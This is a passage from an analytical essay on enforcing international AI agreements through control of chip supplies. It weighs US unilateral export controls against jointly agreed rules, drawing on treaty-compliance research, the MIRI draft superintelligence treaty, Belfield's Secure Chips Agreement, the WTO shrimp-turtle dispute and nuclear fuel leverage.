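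Buchanan and Keohane propose a fuller standard for justified legitimacy, deliberately set below full justice. An institution should not persist in serious injustices, such as violating basic human rights. It should provide benefits that states cannot get otherwise, and its conduct should match its stated procedures and goals. They presume an institution illegitimate unless democracies that respect rights continue to consent to it. Outsiders should also have enough information to judge its performance and challenge the terms of its accountability.

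Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for multilateral bodies, so applying it to enforcement by a national agency stretches it somewhat. Overriding the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would count heavily against the arrangement, as would secrecy, such as the confidential certifications in the June version of the MATCH Act. Lenience towards friendly countries would also be a problem. Buchanan and Keohane criticise the International Monetary Fund for this, citing research that in the 1990s it relaxed its lending standards for countries with powerful patrons.

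China's refusal would matter less to them. They reject the idea that every state must consent, because that would give tyrannies a veto. By their standard, an AI agreement could be legitimate without China, but it would have trouble delivering the benefits that justified it if a leading AI power stayed out.

Supporters of American enforcement can also draw on Buchanan and Keohane, who allow that an institution that falls short on one or two of their conditions can still be legitimate if the alternative is grim, nothing better is feasible, and the institution is able and willing to correct its faults. To use this exception, supporters would have to show that joint enforcement could not work. Buchanan and Keohane also think that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states acting inside an institution than outside one. A developing country might therefore prefer an agreement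 that Washington dominated to BIS acting without an agreement.

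## The case that control of chip supplies makes compliance credible

Supporters of American enforcement worry instead that an agreement resting on consent alone might restrain almost nobody. They would rather pressure a state into stopping its dangerous training runs, even if it resents the pressure, than have an agreement that it respects but ignores. Their case draws on decades of research into arms control, trade and climate treaties, most of it by economists and political scientists who were not thinking about AI.

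### Why each state gains by staying out

If limits on AI lower the risk of a catastrophe that would hit every country, they also protect states that don't accept them. Such a state can free ride on the others' restraint while it keeps training powerful models, selling them abroad and using them in its armed forces. Every government can reason this way, so they may all build systems that each would have preferred nobody to build.

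*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) roughly estimates the size of this problem for greenhouse gases. A country that considers only its own interests counts only the damage its emissions do at home, so it cuts them far too little. If ten equal countries all acted this way, the average carbon price would be a tenth of the efficient level. With countries of their real economic sizes, it would be about 12 percent of that level.

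AI differs from climate change in ways that both strengthen and weaken the free-rider argument. Most of the world's AI computing power is in two countries. They would bear a larger share of any harm than a small emitter does, but they also have the most to gain from a military or commercial lead. Nordhaus assumes that damage rises steadily with emissions, whereas a single unrestrained developer might cause an AI disaster. A government that believed its own models could kill its citizens would have a reason to stop even without a treaty. The free-rider argument is strongest when the rewards of racing are near and governments think the danger is remote or comes mostly from other countries' systems.

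### Easy treaties and demanding ones

One reply is that states mostly keep their treaties without anyone punishing them, as the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued in the 1990s. They blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and recommended technical help and openness over penalties. They also doubted the legitimacy of sanctions, because only major powers can impose them on their own.

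Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties but dispute that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the district's orchestras. She finds that they make no more mistakes at concerts than orchestras in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsing is useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states may have a good record of compliance only because they choose treaties they would have little reason to break.

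Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states depart far from what they would have done without it. They show how depth relates to punishment using two states that each charge 100 percent tariffs and agree to cut them. Both gain from the cuts, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complied. If one cheats, the other suspends the treaty. Suspension for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but in general, a state must stand to lose at least as much from punishment as it would gain by cheating.

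History partly supports this argument. The SALT II arms treaty had no penalties, and its limits allowed the superpowers to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, roughly the increase both had already planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers also exceeded the limit.

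Oil tanker regulation is a closer parallel to chip controls. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit how much oil the tankers discharged at sea, with little success. In 1978 they agreed to require separate ballast tanks instead, and ports could detain or turn away a ship that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Shipowners disliked the expensive tanks, but nearly all of them complied. Inspectors could check for the tanks more easily than they could monitor discharges at sea, and every shipowner needed access to the ports. However, these penalties came from a treaty, and no single country administered them.

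American trade policy offers some precedent for a country acting alone. Between 1974 and 1994, in half of the cases it took to the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation without waiting for the GATT to act. Some scholars cited by Downs and colleagues credit this pressure with persuading other countries to accept the WTO's stronger procedures for settling disputes. If those scholars are right, unilateral enforcement can be a step towards enforcement that other states have agreed to.

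There are exceptions. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the START treaty cut the strategic warheads it counted by about 40 percent. Neither treaty had enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues discount such agreements because they came as the Soviet system was ending, but that explanation is less convincing for the 1987 treaty, which the Soviet government signed four years before the country broke up. Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A serious AI accident might likewise do more to change what governments want than any threat to their chip supply.

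### When states would really carry out the punishment

There is no world government to enforce treaties, so the members have to do it themselves. The economist Scott Barrett studied such treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and later examined how many states they could keep as members. Enforcement is difficult because punishing a state that leaves often hurts the members who impose the punishment.

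A small example with invented numbers shows the logic of the model in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). Each state that restrains itself loses 5 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. If six states restrain themselves, each receives 6 and loses 5, for a net gain of 1. If one leaves, the other five only break even, so they lose nothing by abandoning the agreement in response. This makes their threat to abandon it credible, so every state stays.

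With twenty states, each has a net gain of 15. If one leaves, the remaining nineteen still gain 14 each and would gain nothing if they stopped cooperating. They therefore continue, and the state that left gains 19 without contributing. Every state can foresee this, so the threat to stop cooperating no longer keeps any of them in. Barrett concludes that nearly 200 countries can sustain full cooperation this way only when the total gains are small.

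Cutting off chips could let members punish an outsider without resuming dangerous AI development themselves. Nordhaus calls this kind of penalty external because it comes from a separate relationship, such as trade.

Barrett also separates the problem of getting states to join a treaty from the problem of getting them to comply, which Downs and colleagues treat together. International law requires states to keep the treaties they have joined, but doesn't require them to join, so an agreement could fail because too few states signed, even if every member complied. Barrett finds that a penalty strong enough to stop states leaving generally also stops them cheating, since a member can do no more harm by cheating than by leaving. This assumes that other members would notice cheating as they would notice a withdrawal, but a government might be able to hide a data centre.

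### A climate club with and without penalties

Nordhaus tested external penalties with a model of 15 countries and regions. Members of his climate club adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. Each region joins or stays out according to its own economic interest. In one example, the minimum price is $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and the United States is deciding whether to join a club that already includes the other rich countries.

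| Effect on the United States, in billions of dollars a year | Joins | Stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| 4 percent tariff on non-members | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Without a penalty, the United States does better outside by $8.2 billion a year. With the tariff, it does better inside by $44.1 billion.

Nordhaus ran the full model for 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined when the tariff was zero. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of a few percent were enough for full participation. At $50, a 5 percent tariff secured more than 90 percent of the possible gains. He also started the model with a coalition of the countries that had taken on binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and without penalties it collapsed in every run.

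Tariffs were much less effective when the club required a higher carbon price. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not get every region to join. With medium tariffs, the global average carbon price was lower than when the club required $50, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff and a small club could not do them much harm. A strict AI agreement could have the same problem if states would rather lose access to chips than accept its limits.

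A newer paper, *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour, 2025), supports the basic idea with a more detailed treatment of trade. It finds that a climate club could achieve 33 to 68 percent of the emissions cuts that ideal carbon pricing would. Carbon border taxes that offer no reward for joining would achieve only 3.4 percent.

A country can profit from a modest tariff, but when the US government blocks a chip export, Nvidia loses a sale. In the example, tariffs on the remaining outsiders provide $36.7 billion of the $44.1 billion the United States gains by joining. Without that income, the United States would still join, but it would gain only $7.4 billion. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, but China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earth metals.

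Models of embargoes and other trade sanctions give more mixed results. Eichner and Pethig (2015) find that a threat to embargo free riders can be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending on how much the countries differ. In some cases an embargo would hold the agreement together, but nobody would believe that the members would impose it. *Boon or Bane?* (2018), a study of trade sanctions and environmental agreements, suggests that threats help to complete a coalition only once it is large enough. The US government might reply that a coalition's share of chip supply matters more than its number of members, but that reply is weaker if some supplier countries don't cooperate.

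Nordhaus wants states to amend trade law to allow the club's tariffs, because fitting them under the existing rules would raise doubts about their legitimacy and durability. He does not propose that one country enforce the club under its own law. His model supports penalties, but it offers little support for the US imposing them without its allies' consent.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, shows how a believable threat can work without being carried out. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and a WTO panel ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due to begin.

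Barrett doubts that bigger threats would always work better, because severe punishments tend to be less credible. He also asks who should decide what a country owes and how harshly to punish it. He warns that blunt trade restrictions used to enforce an unfair agreement could start a trade war. Governments that fear a penalty may also insist on weaker obligations. In an AI agreement, they might accept strong enforcement only if the limits were so loose that they never expected to break them.

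### Plans to make chips the reward and the penalty

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe proposes an agreement centred on the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their most advanced AI systems to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe AI, and keep non-members from undermining the other two commitments. An intergovernmental organisation would issue safety standards, which member states would put into their own law. Experts from the organisation and other member states would check compliance. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and AI software. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly proposes that states without internationally certified AI regulation be barred from importing advanced chips.

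Chips for Peace would use chip supplies both to reward members and to penalise outsiders. A developing country that joined might also get subsidised access to AI models, computing capacity of its own or cash. O'Keefe thinks such countries should take the lead in defining these benefits and help shape the whole agreement from the start. Benefit-sharing is partly meant to make the agreement legitimate, and O'Keefe expects members to want procedures that restrain the most powerful among them. The plan allows for extraterritorial law enforcement by influential members such as the United States, but only as one tool among several.

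O'Keefe warns that the agreement would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and stayed out of it. *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a comment in JOLT Digest, supports the plan but cautions that excluded states could develop their own chips and form a rival coalition. It recommends inviting states that could become technologically independent, even if they are not like-minded.

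### Leverage over China and over allies

Some supporters of export controls think China would accept a mutual halt only if it expected to lose the race otherwise. If it had as many chips as the United States, it would have a good chance of winning and little reason to stop. They therefore argue that Washington should ease the controls only as part of a deal, just as states give up weapons under an arms treaty. They add that the controls have already caused their diplomatic damage, and that lifting them early would not restore much trust.

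But a deal needs trust as well as leverage. The United States introduced the controls to preserve its lead, not to obtain a halt, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that it would use any negotiation for the same purpose. The argument that China should agree to stop because it expects to lose also implies that the United States has less reason to stop if it expects to win. Leverage over China would therefore produce a halt only if Washington also wanted one.

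The sponsors of the MATCH Act make a similar claim about allies. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026), a press release, presents the bill's 150-day deadline as leverage for diplomacy. In it, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, complains that foreign suppliers "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll" while American companies bear the cost of the controls. The Dutch have a lot to lose by matching those controls. Chipmaking equipment is their largest export to China, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, another supporter quoted in the release.

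This is a free-rider problem, since each supplier can profit from sales that the others give up. The deadline might solve it by making delay pointless, because Dutch companies would lose the sales either way. But the sponsors are predicting that this will work, and the Netherlands and Japan adopted their 2023 controls without a deadline in an American statute. The release also describes the bill's purpose as preserving the American lead over China. Even if the deadline worked, it would show only that Washington can align its allies' export rules, which is easier than getting a rival to limit its own AI.

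### Joining because exclusion is worse

In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that states can voluntarily join an international institution and still be worse off than before it existed. They stay because the states that benefit could carry on without them, an ability Gruber calls "go-it-alone power". His main cases are European monetary union and NAFTA, the North American trade agreement.

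Suppose the main suppliers agreed to sell advanced chips only to countries that accepted AI limits. Indonesia might have preferred the old open market, but now it could only accept the limits and buy chips, or refuse them and go without. It would probably accept, even though either choice would leave it worse off than before. By Hurd's test this would still be coercion, so Gruber helps explain why states might take part but doesn't show that they would regard the agreement as legitimate.

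The argument works less well for China. The suppliers could get most of the agreement's benefit without Indonesia, but without China one of the two leading AI powers would remain unrestrained, so China could hold out for better terms. States might also respond to a dominant coalition by organising against it. Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praises Gruber's insight into why states join institutions but disputes his explanation for why such balancing has declined.

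### A condition for joining

A simple inequality puts this case and the objection about American rule on the same scale. It is an illustration, and does not come from any of the works above. A state joins when

(p − q)L > g + d

- L is the loss the state would suffer if it could not get chips.
- p is the chance that it loses them if it stays outside.
- q is the chance that it loses them even though it joins and complies.
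- g is the gain from remaining unrestrained, after subtracting any extra danger to the state itself.
- d is the cost of accepting what looks like American rule, such as anger at home or a loss of independence.

The left side is the protection a state gains by joining. If joining barely changes its chance of losing chips, the threat gives it little reason to join, even if it needs them badly. The right side is what the state gives up by joining.

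Take L = 10, p = 0.8, q = 0.1, g = 4 and d = 1. All these numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters. The left side is 7 and the right side is 5, so the state joins. Changing any one of three terms reverses the result:

| Change | (p − q)L | g + d | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7 | 5 | Joins |
| d rises to 4 | 7 | 8 | Stays out |
| p falls to 0.5 | 4 | 5 | Stays out |
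| q rises to 0.4 | 4 | 5 | Stays out |

Supporters of American enforcement mostly rely on a high p. If BIS can act without waiting for the Dutch or Japanese governments, a state that stays out is more likely to lose its chips. But acting alone could raise d, and it could raise q if other governments feared that the US would cut them off over an unrelated dispute. It might even lower p if resentful allies stopped looking for smugglers. Broader consent could lower d and q, but p would also fall if every supplier had a veto over punishment.

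A state might sign the agreement and still cheat if inspectors would probably miss a secret training run. A state that has joined has already accepted d, so it compares the gain from cheating with the added risk of losing its chips. With the starting numbers, complying is the better choice only if cheating carries more than a 50 percent chance of losing them.

Nobody has measured these terms for any real state, and governments do not decide by formula, but there is evidence on each term. The history of the nuclear and ozone treaties bears on whether resentment of unequal or coercive rules keeps states out. Past disputes over sanctions bear on whether allies help keep p high. China's progress in making its own chips affects L, and Washington's record of keeping promises affects q.

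## Proposals to put the pressure under jointly agreed rules

Someone other than the US Commerce Department could decide when a state loses its chips. On a middle view, coercion is acceptable if the state applying it and other states have agreed on what counts as a violation, what penalties may follow and when they must stop. Supporters of strong enforcement would keep most of the threat, and states that fear American rule would get some protection against arbitrary cutoffs.

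How much protection they would get depends on who decides that a state has broken the rules, who can block that decision, whether the most powerful members accept the same limits as everyone else, and how a state that has lost its chips gets them back. In the joining condition, the rules for imposing and ending penalties mainly affect q, the chance that a state loses its chips even though it complies. Limits on the powerful members mainly affect d, the disadvantage of accepting what looks like foreign rule.

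### A council of the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has produced an unusually detailed design. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty to halt the advance of general AI until developers can continue safely, possibly for decades. It would work like this:

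- Members ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), which is less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above 10²² need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Within 120 days, members place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in declared facilities under monitoring.
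- Members can generally buy AI chips from one another. They presume they will refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members.
- A member that suspects another of cheating notifies it. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If that fails, the accuser can take the case to an Executive Council.
- If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.
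- As a last resort, members may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres.

The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Either member can also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the monitoring.

The United States and China would both have to halt their most advanced AI development, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead. This answers much of the complaint that chip controls exist to preserve that lead. China would also gain access to AI chips that US rules now deny it.

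But the Council could not find either power in breach without that power's own vote. The draft instead relies on the two governments watching each other. Each runs its own verification effort and receives everything the technical body learns. If one has credible evidence that the other is cheating, it may take a Protective Action without waiting for the Council. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as kill switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chip clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

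Allied suppliers would have limited say. Suppose the Netherlands joined and ASML wanted to sell its machine to the Chinese factory. Selling chipmaking equipment, even between members, requires the Council's consensus, so Washington could block the sale. Beijing could likewise block a sale to a factory in Arizona. The Dutch government could presumably still refuse an export licence, but it could not approve a sale by itself. The Netherlands would genuinely consent when it ratified the agreement, but two other governments would make many of the decisions afterwards.

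Under the draft, a state that takes a Protective Action, such as attacking a data centre, must publicly explain its conditions for stopping. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, the target surrenders or destroys the relevant hardware, or the acting state itself judges that the threat has passed. The draft has no comparable rule for lifting sanctions or returning hardware, so a government under trade restrictions might not know what would end them. A non-member has a clearer way to get chips, since it can join.

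### A certificate for buying chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, University of Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that builds on existing export controls and does not call for a halt. He models it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the nuclear material that countries can export to states that do not comply with international safeguards.

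Under Belfield's proposal, states would first regulate their own developers, for example by requiring a risk assessment before the largest training runs. An International AI Agency would then develop common safeguards and monitor whether states followed them. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state not found compliant. The restriction would not cover small purchases or ordinary chips.

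He would build up to this in stages. Chip companies would first record sales in a shared registry, and six large firms would be enough to start it. Auditors would later check who held the chips. Newer chips might also contain a component that slows or stops them unless an outside party keeps renewing its approval. This would extend the penalty to chips a country already has, which would make control of the approvals very important.

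Saudi Arabia is one of the large buyers that Belfield expected to resent such limits. If the agency found Saudi regulation inadequate, the suppliers would hold back a large order. The Saudi government could then pass a stricter law and admit inspectors. Belfield says the suppliers "can" reassess at that point, but sets no deadline and does not require them to resume sales. The MATCH Act's release clause has the same weakness.

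His account of the agreement also lacks a voting rule, so it is unclear whether the agency or the exporting governments would make the final finding, or whether any of them could veto it. American developers would have to accept regulation and monitoring, but they could continue to train the most powerful models. The same paper proposes a project led by the United States and its allies to train such models. The agreement therefore restrains the leading power much less than the MIRI draft does. It would also be hard to use against the United States, because other suppliers would have to cut off the country that designs most of the chips.

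Belfield acknowledges that critics could call the agreement unfair and arrogant, as they have the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for letting only some states have a dangerous capability. He replies that chip controls already affect the whole world market and have bipartisan support in the US, so critics should compare his plan with those controls. The plan does fairly well by that comparison, since a state would at least know what kind of regulation could restore its access to chips. But a government that considers the existing controls illegitimate has little reason to accept them as the baseline.

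Belfield similarly replies that the current controls cut China off from advanced chips, while his agreement would give it a way to regain access. But he also expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, because of US-China rivalry, China's objections to the controls and allied fears of espionage. If he is right about the membership, China would need a certificate from a body run by its rivals, in which it had no vote, so it would have little chance of regaining access in practice.

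### Two rulers instead of one

Governments such as Indonesia's or Brazil's may not much prefer taking orders from the US and China to taking them from the US alone. Under the MIRI draft, the Council can amend the treaty whenever its members agree. Other states can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council doesn't have to adopt anything they propose. A state that dislikes a change can leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it must first hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Because leaving means giving up this hardware, a state's decision to stay is weak evidence that it consents.

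Requiring two rivals to agree gives other states some protection. The Council could order Brazil to give up hardware only if the American and Chinese governments both agreed that Brazil had broken the rules, so neither could use the Council to pursue its own quarrel with Brazil. But either government could also veto action against a friendly state that had cheated, so lowering q for honest states could also lower the risk that dishonest ones face.

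Scher and colleagues defend the small Council partly because the United States and China lead in AI. They argue that no agreement could work without these two countries, which will have an outsized influence whatever the agreement says. A small Council can also change the rules quickly as the technology changes, and it can add members later. Scher and colleagues expect most other governments to join once they understand the danger. In a separate post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes giving members access to shared computing clusters, with technical assistance and cost-sharing for poorer countries.

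These replies explain why the two powers would need a large role, but they do not show that other states' role must be so small. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, proposes similar limits on AI but very different institutions.

| | Two-member council | Fifteen-member council |
| --- | --- | --- |
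| Members | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Approval of an inspection at a suspected site | Both must agree | Majority vote |
| Overall policy | Set by the council | Set by a conference with one vote per member state |
| Information on declared training runs | Goes to the United States and China | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation |
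| Running costs | Paid by council members | Shared by all member states |

In the fifteen-member version, other states could outvote the United States and approve an inspection of an American data centre. That would bind the leading powers more than a council on which each can protect itself. It might also keep them from joining, since Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to accept only an agreement that serves their security and economic interests. Both versions deny AI chips to non-members, so a broader council would not help a state that refuses to join.

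### Regulating states that never agreed

Under the general law of treaties, an agreement cannot create duties for a state that has not consented to it. A member that refuses under its own law to sell to such a state usually does not break this rule, because it is deciding about its own trade.

The effect on outsiders would still be severe. Under the MIRI draft, a country with no AI programme would lose access to AI chips because it had not joined. Members would also need permission to sell it other advanced chips, which include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops.

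The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that a single reckless project outside the agreement could cancel out everyone else's restraint. Non-members could also host banned research, attract AI researchers and undercut companies that follow the rules. Members would have to pay to monitor even harmless non-members. The draft would still let non-members rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, although Scher and colleagues say members could ban that too if necessary.

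This is a strong argument for restricting a state that has many chips or a serious AI programme, but a weaker one for restricting a poor country that wants a few hundred chips for its hospitals and universities and would accept inspectors. The draft's "presumption of denial" technically allows members to sell to such a country case by case.

The draft justifies Protective Actions by the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, and members promise not to treat a proportionate action as aggression. That promise would not bind a non-member, which could still object if members bombed its data centre. Many international lawyers would also deny that self-defence covers a threat still years away. The Council would review each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues argue that states will act against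 such threats whatever a treaty says, and that written limits can help prevent misuse.

### A dispute over shrimp and turtles

No state has tried either design, but judges have considered a related case, in which a powerful country used access to its market to spread its own rules. Shrimp nets can trap and drown sea turtles, so in 1987 the United States required its own shrimp boats in certain waters to fit their nets with devices that let turtles escape, or to limit how long they towed the nets. A later law, Section 609, barred shrimp from countries that Washington had not certified as protecting turtles adequately. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization.

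In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, ruled against the United States. The WTO's guide, *Understanding the WTO*, stresses that the United States lost because it had discriminated between countries, not because it had tried to protect the environment. The United States had given countries in the western hemisphere, mainly in the Caribbean, money, technical help and more time to adopt the devices. It had also negotiated a turtle convention in that region but made no serious effort to negotiate with the four Asian countries.

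The ban was also rigid. In practice, the United States required other countries to run essentially the same programme as its own, and it rejected shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat had used the device.

The State Department issued new guidelines in 1999. A foreign programme only had to be comparable in effectiveness to the US one, and boats that used the devices could export to the United States even from an uncertified country. Washington also began serious talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Congress did not change the wording of Section 609.

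Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States had to conclude an agreement, not just negotiate, before banning imports. Otherwise, it said, there would be an "absurd situation" in which any country could offer talks on its own standards, fail to reach a deal and then impose those standards anyway.

The WTO Appellate Body rejected this argument in 2001. The United States had to give exporting countries comparable chances to negotiate and do so in good faith. But an agreement might still prove impossible, according to an account of the ruling by IATP, an American institute that follows trade policy. Requiring one would have given each negotiating partner something close to a veto. The ban therefore survived, although the lower panel had approved it only on condition that the United States kept trying to reach an agreement.

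Chang, a legal scholar, takes the rulings to mean that a country can defend a unilateral import ban on environmental grounds if it avoids unfair discrimination. Under the same approach to chips, Washington would negotiate with Indonesia as seriously as with Japan, and accept foreign safety rules that differed from American ones but worked as well. It could also let an Indonesian data centre that admitted inspectors buy chips even if Indonesia had not joined the agreement. Washington could do all this without giving other states a veto over enforcement.

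Malaysia's objection still has force, because an opportunity to negotiate is much less than consent. *Mainstreaming environment through jurisprudence* (Srivastava and Ahuja, 2002), a study for India, found that the embargo did the country negligible economic harm, since the turtle devices cost little. Srivastava and Ahuja were more concerned about what the final ruling would mean for developing countries, because it confirmed the right of WTO members to take such measures. So even a rule that cost little and had survived judicial review could trouble the countries subject to it, and limits on AI would cost them far more.

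### Why trade law cannot settle the matter

The United States defended its shrimp ban under a WTO exception for conserving natural resources. That exception applies only if a country also restricts its own producers, as the United States had done with its shrimp boats. It also forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, so the unequal negotiations counted against the ban.

In a dispute over AI chips, the United States would probably rely on the separate exception for national security, which has no equivalent requirement to restrain one's own industry or negotiate evenly with others. Governments must invoke this exception in good faith, but that still leaves them a lot of room. The United States could win the dispute while American companies went on training the models that the agreement was meant to stop.

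The shrimp case also concerned goods entering the United States. Goods that a Dutch company sells to a Chinese one may never cross the American border, so a ruling on import bans does little to settle whether the US government may stop the sale. The case took more than four years from the creation of the first panels to the final ruling. The MIRI draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself, because a dangerous training run could finish long before a trade court reached a decision.

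States that wanted the protections from the shrimp case would therefore have to write them into the AI agreement. The agreement could require the enforcing states to limit their own developers first, offer every country comparable terms, and restore chip sales by a set deadline after inspectors confirmed compliance. It would also need a panel that could rule within days, with no state able to veto a finding against itself. Even then, a state deciding whether to join would have to judge whether Washington would keep to those limits.

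## Whether coercion keeps states out: the nuclear and ozone treaties

Nearly every state eventually joined the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, even though both involved visible coercion. Governments that stayed out risked losing access to goods they wanted, and in the nuclear case many of the threats came from the United States. Some states may have joined in spite of the threats, though, and a government that joins can still cooperate grudgingly, so it matters which states resisted and what they objected to.

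### Reactor fuel as leverage

Under the NPT, the five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons. All other members promise not to acquire any, and they accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and accounts for their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

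Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the easily split isotope than natural uranium. The United States had a monopoly on enriching fuel for the most common type of reactor until 1975, according to GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), a review by Congress's audit office. From 1970 to 1973, American companies also supplied 86 percent of the reactor capacity that non-communist countries imported. A country that relied on those reactors would need fuel for decades. Enrichment plants can also make material for bombs, and so can reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel. The United States therefore tried to keep both kinds of plant from spreading.

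South Korea faced this leverage in the 1970s. The Nixon administration was reducing the American military presence in Asia, and President Park Chung-hee wanted at least the ability to build a bomb quickly. His government approached Canada for reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) traces what followed through declassified documents. American officials first suggested a multinational reprocessing centre, but this gave Seoul another offer to bargain with, so they turned to the sellers. France agreed to withdraw if someone compensated it. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and Washington warned that it would end all nuclear trade with South Korea. Seoul began to back down in January 1976.

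South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, while Canada was making ratification a condition of its reactor sale. This pressure therefore did not keep South Korea out of the treaty.

Taiwan, which had ratified in 1970, came under similar pressure. American officials pushed it to give up reprocessing work in the 1970s and to shut down a research reactor in 1988. Taiwan complied, but it also looked for other suppliers. American companies had built all six of its power reactors, and in 1980 it invited their foreign competitors to bid for the next two. Taiwan required the winning bidder's government to promise enough enriched fuel for the plant's 40-year life.

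### An American law changes the terms

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that ran with American heavy water. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (*Public Law 95-242*, 1978). The Act committed the United States to supplying fuel reliably to countries with good non-proliferation policies, but set conditions that went beyond the NPT. A buyer that was not a recognised nuclear-weapon state had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, even if it had never joined the treaty. The president had to seek new terms in existing supply agreements with 25 countries, Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community) and the IAEA.

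Those terms included a wider American veto over reprocessing. For example, if a country used French fuel in an American reactor, it would need American permission to reprocess that fuel. The foreign direct product rule is similar in that it also covers goods that others make using American technology. But the veto over foreign fuel would apply only once the other government had signed a new agreement.

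American negotiators started with the partners they thought most likely to agree, but by 1981 they had revised only the agreements with Australia, Canada, Indonesia and the IAEA. Seventeen countries and Euratom still had their old ones. According to US officials, 12 of these partners already met the Act's main new requirement, safeguards on all their facilities, so many of the holdouts had little objection to inspections. They objected to the veto over reprocessing, or to one country changing the terms of a deal that both had signed.

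The most prominent refusal came from Euratom. Under the Act, US exports to Euratom could continue only if it agreed within a month to renegotiate its agreements with the United States. It declined, and the exports stopped. In July 1978 it offered to "discuss" the agreements, on the condition that reprocessing not be discussed until an international study had finished. Washington accepted, and the exports resumed. The study ended in February 1980 with the conclusion that proliferation worries alone were no reason to defer reprocessing. A year later Euratom had still not begun any talks it was willing to call negotiations, and the president extended its exemption again.

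GAO traced the deadlock mainly to an older disagreement about reprocessing, but it also found that the Europeans resented the unilateral law and seemed insulted by the cut-off. Some American officials thought the export ban had not helped. Washington later gave several partners long-term advance consent to reprocess. *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (Greenberg, 2019) describes this history as "systematic dismantling". Congress did not receive a new Euratom agreement until 1995, when GAO's *Proposed U.S.-EURATOM Agreement* examined whether it contained the consent rights the law required.

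### India and the fuel for Tarapur

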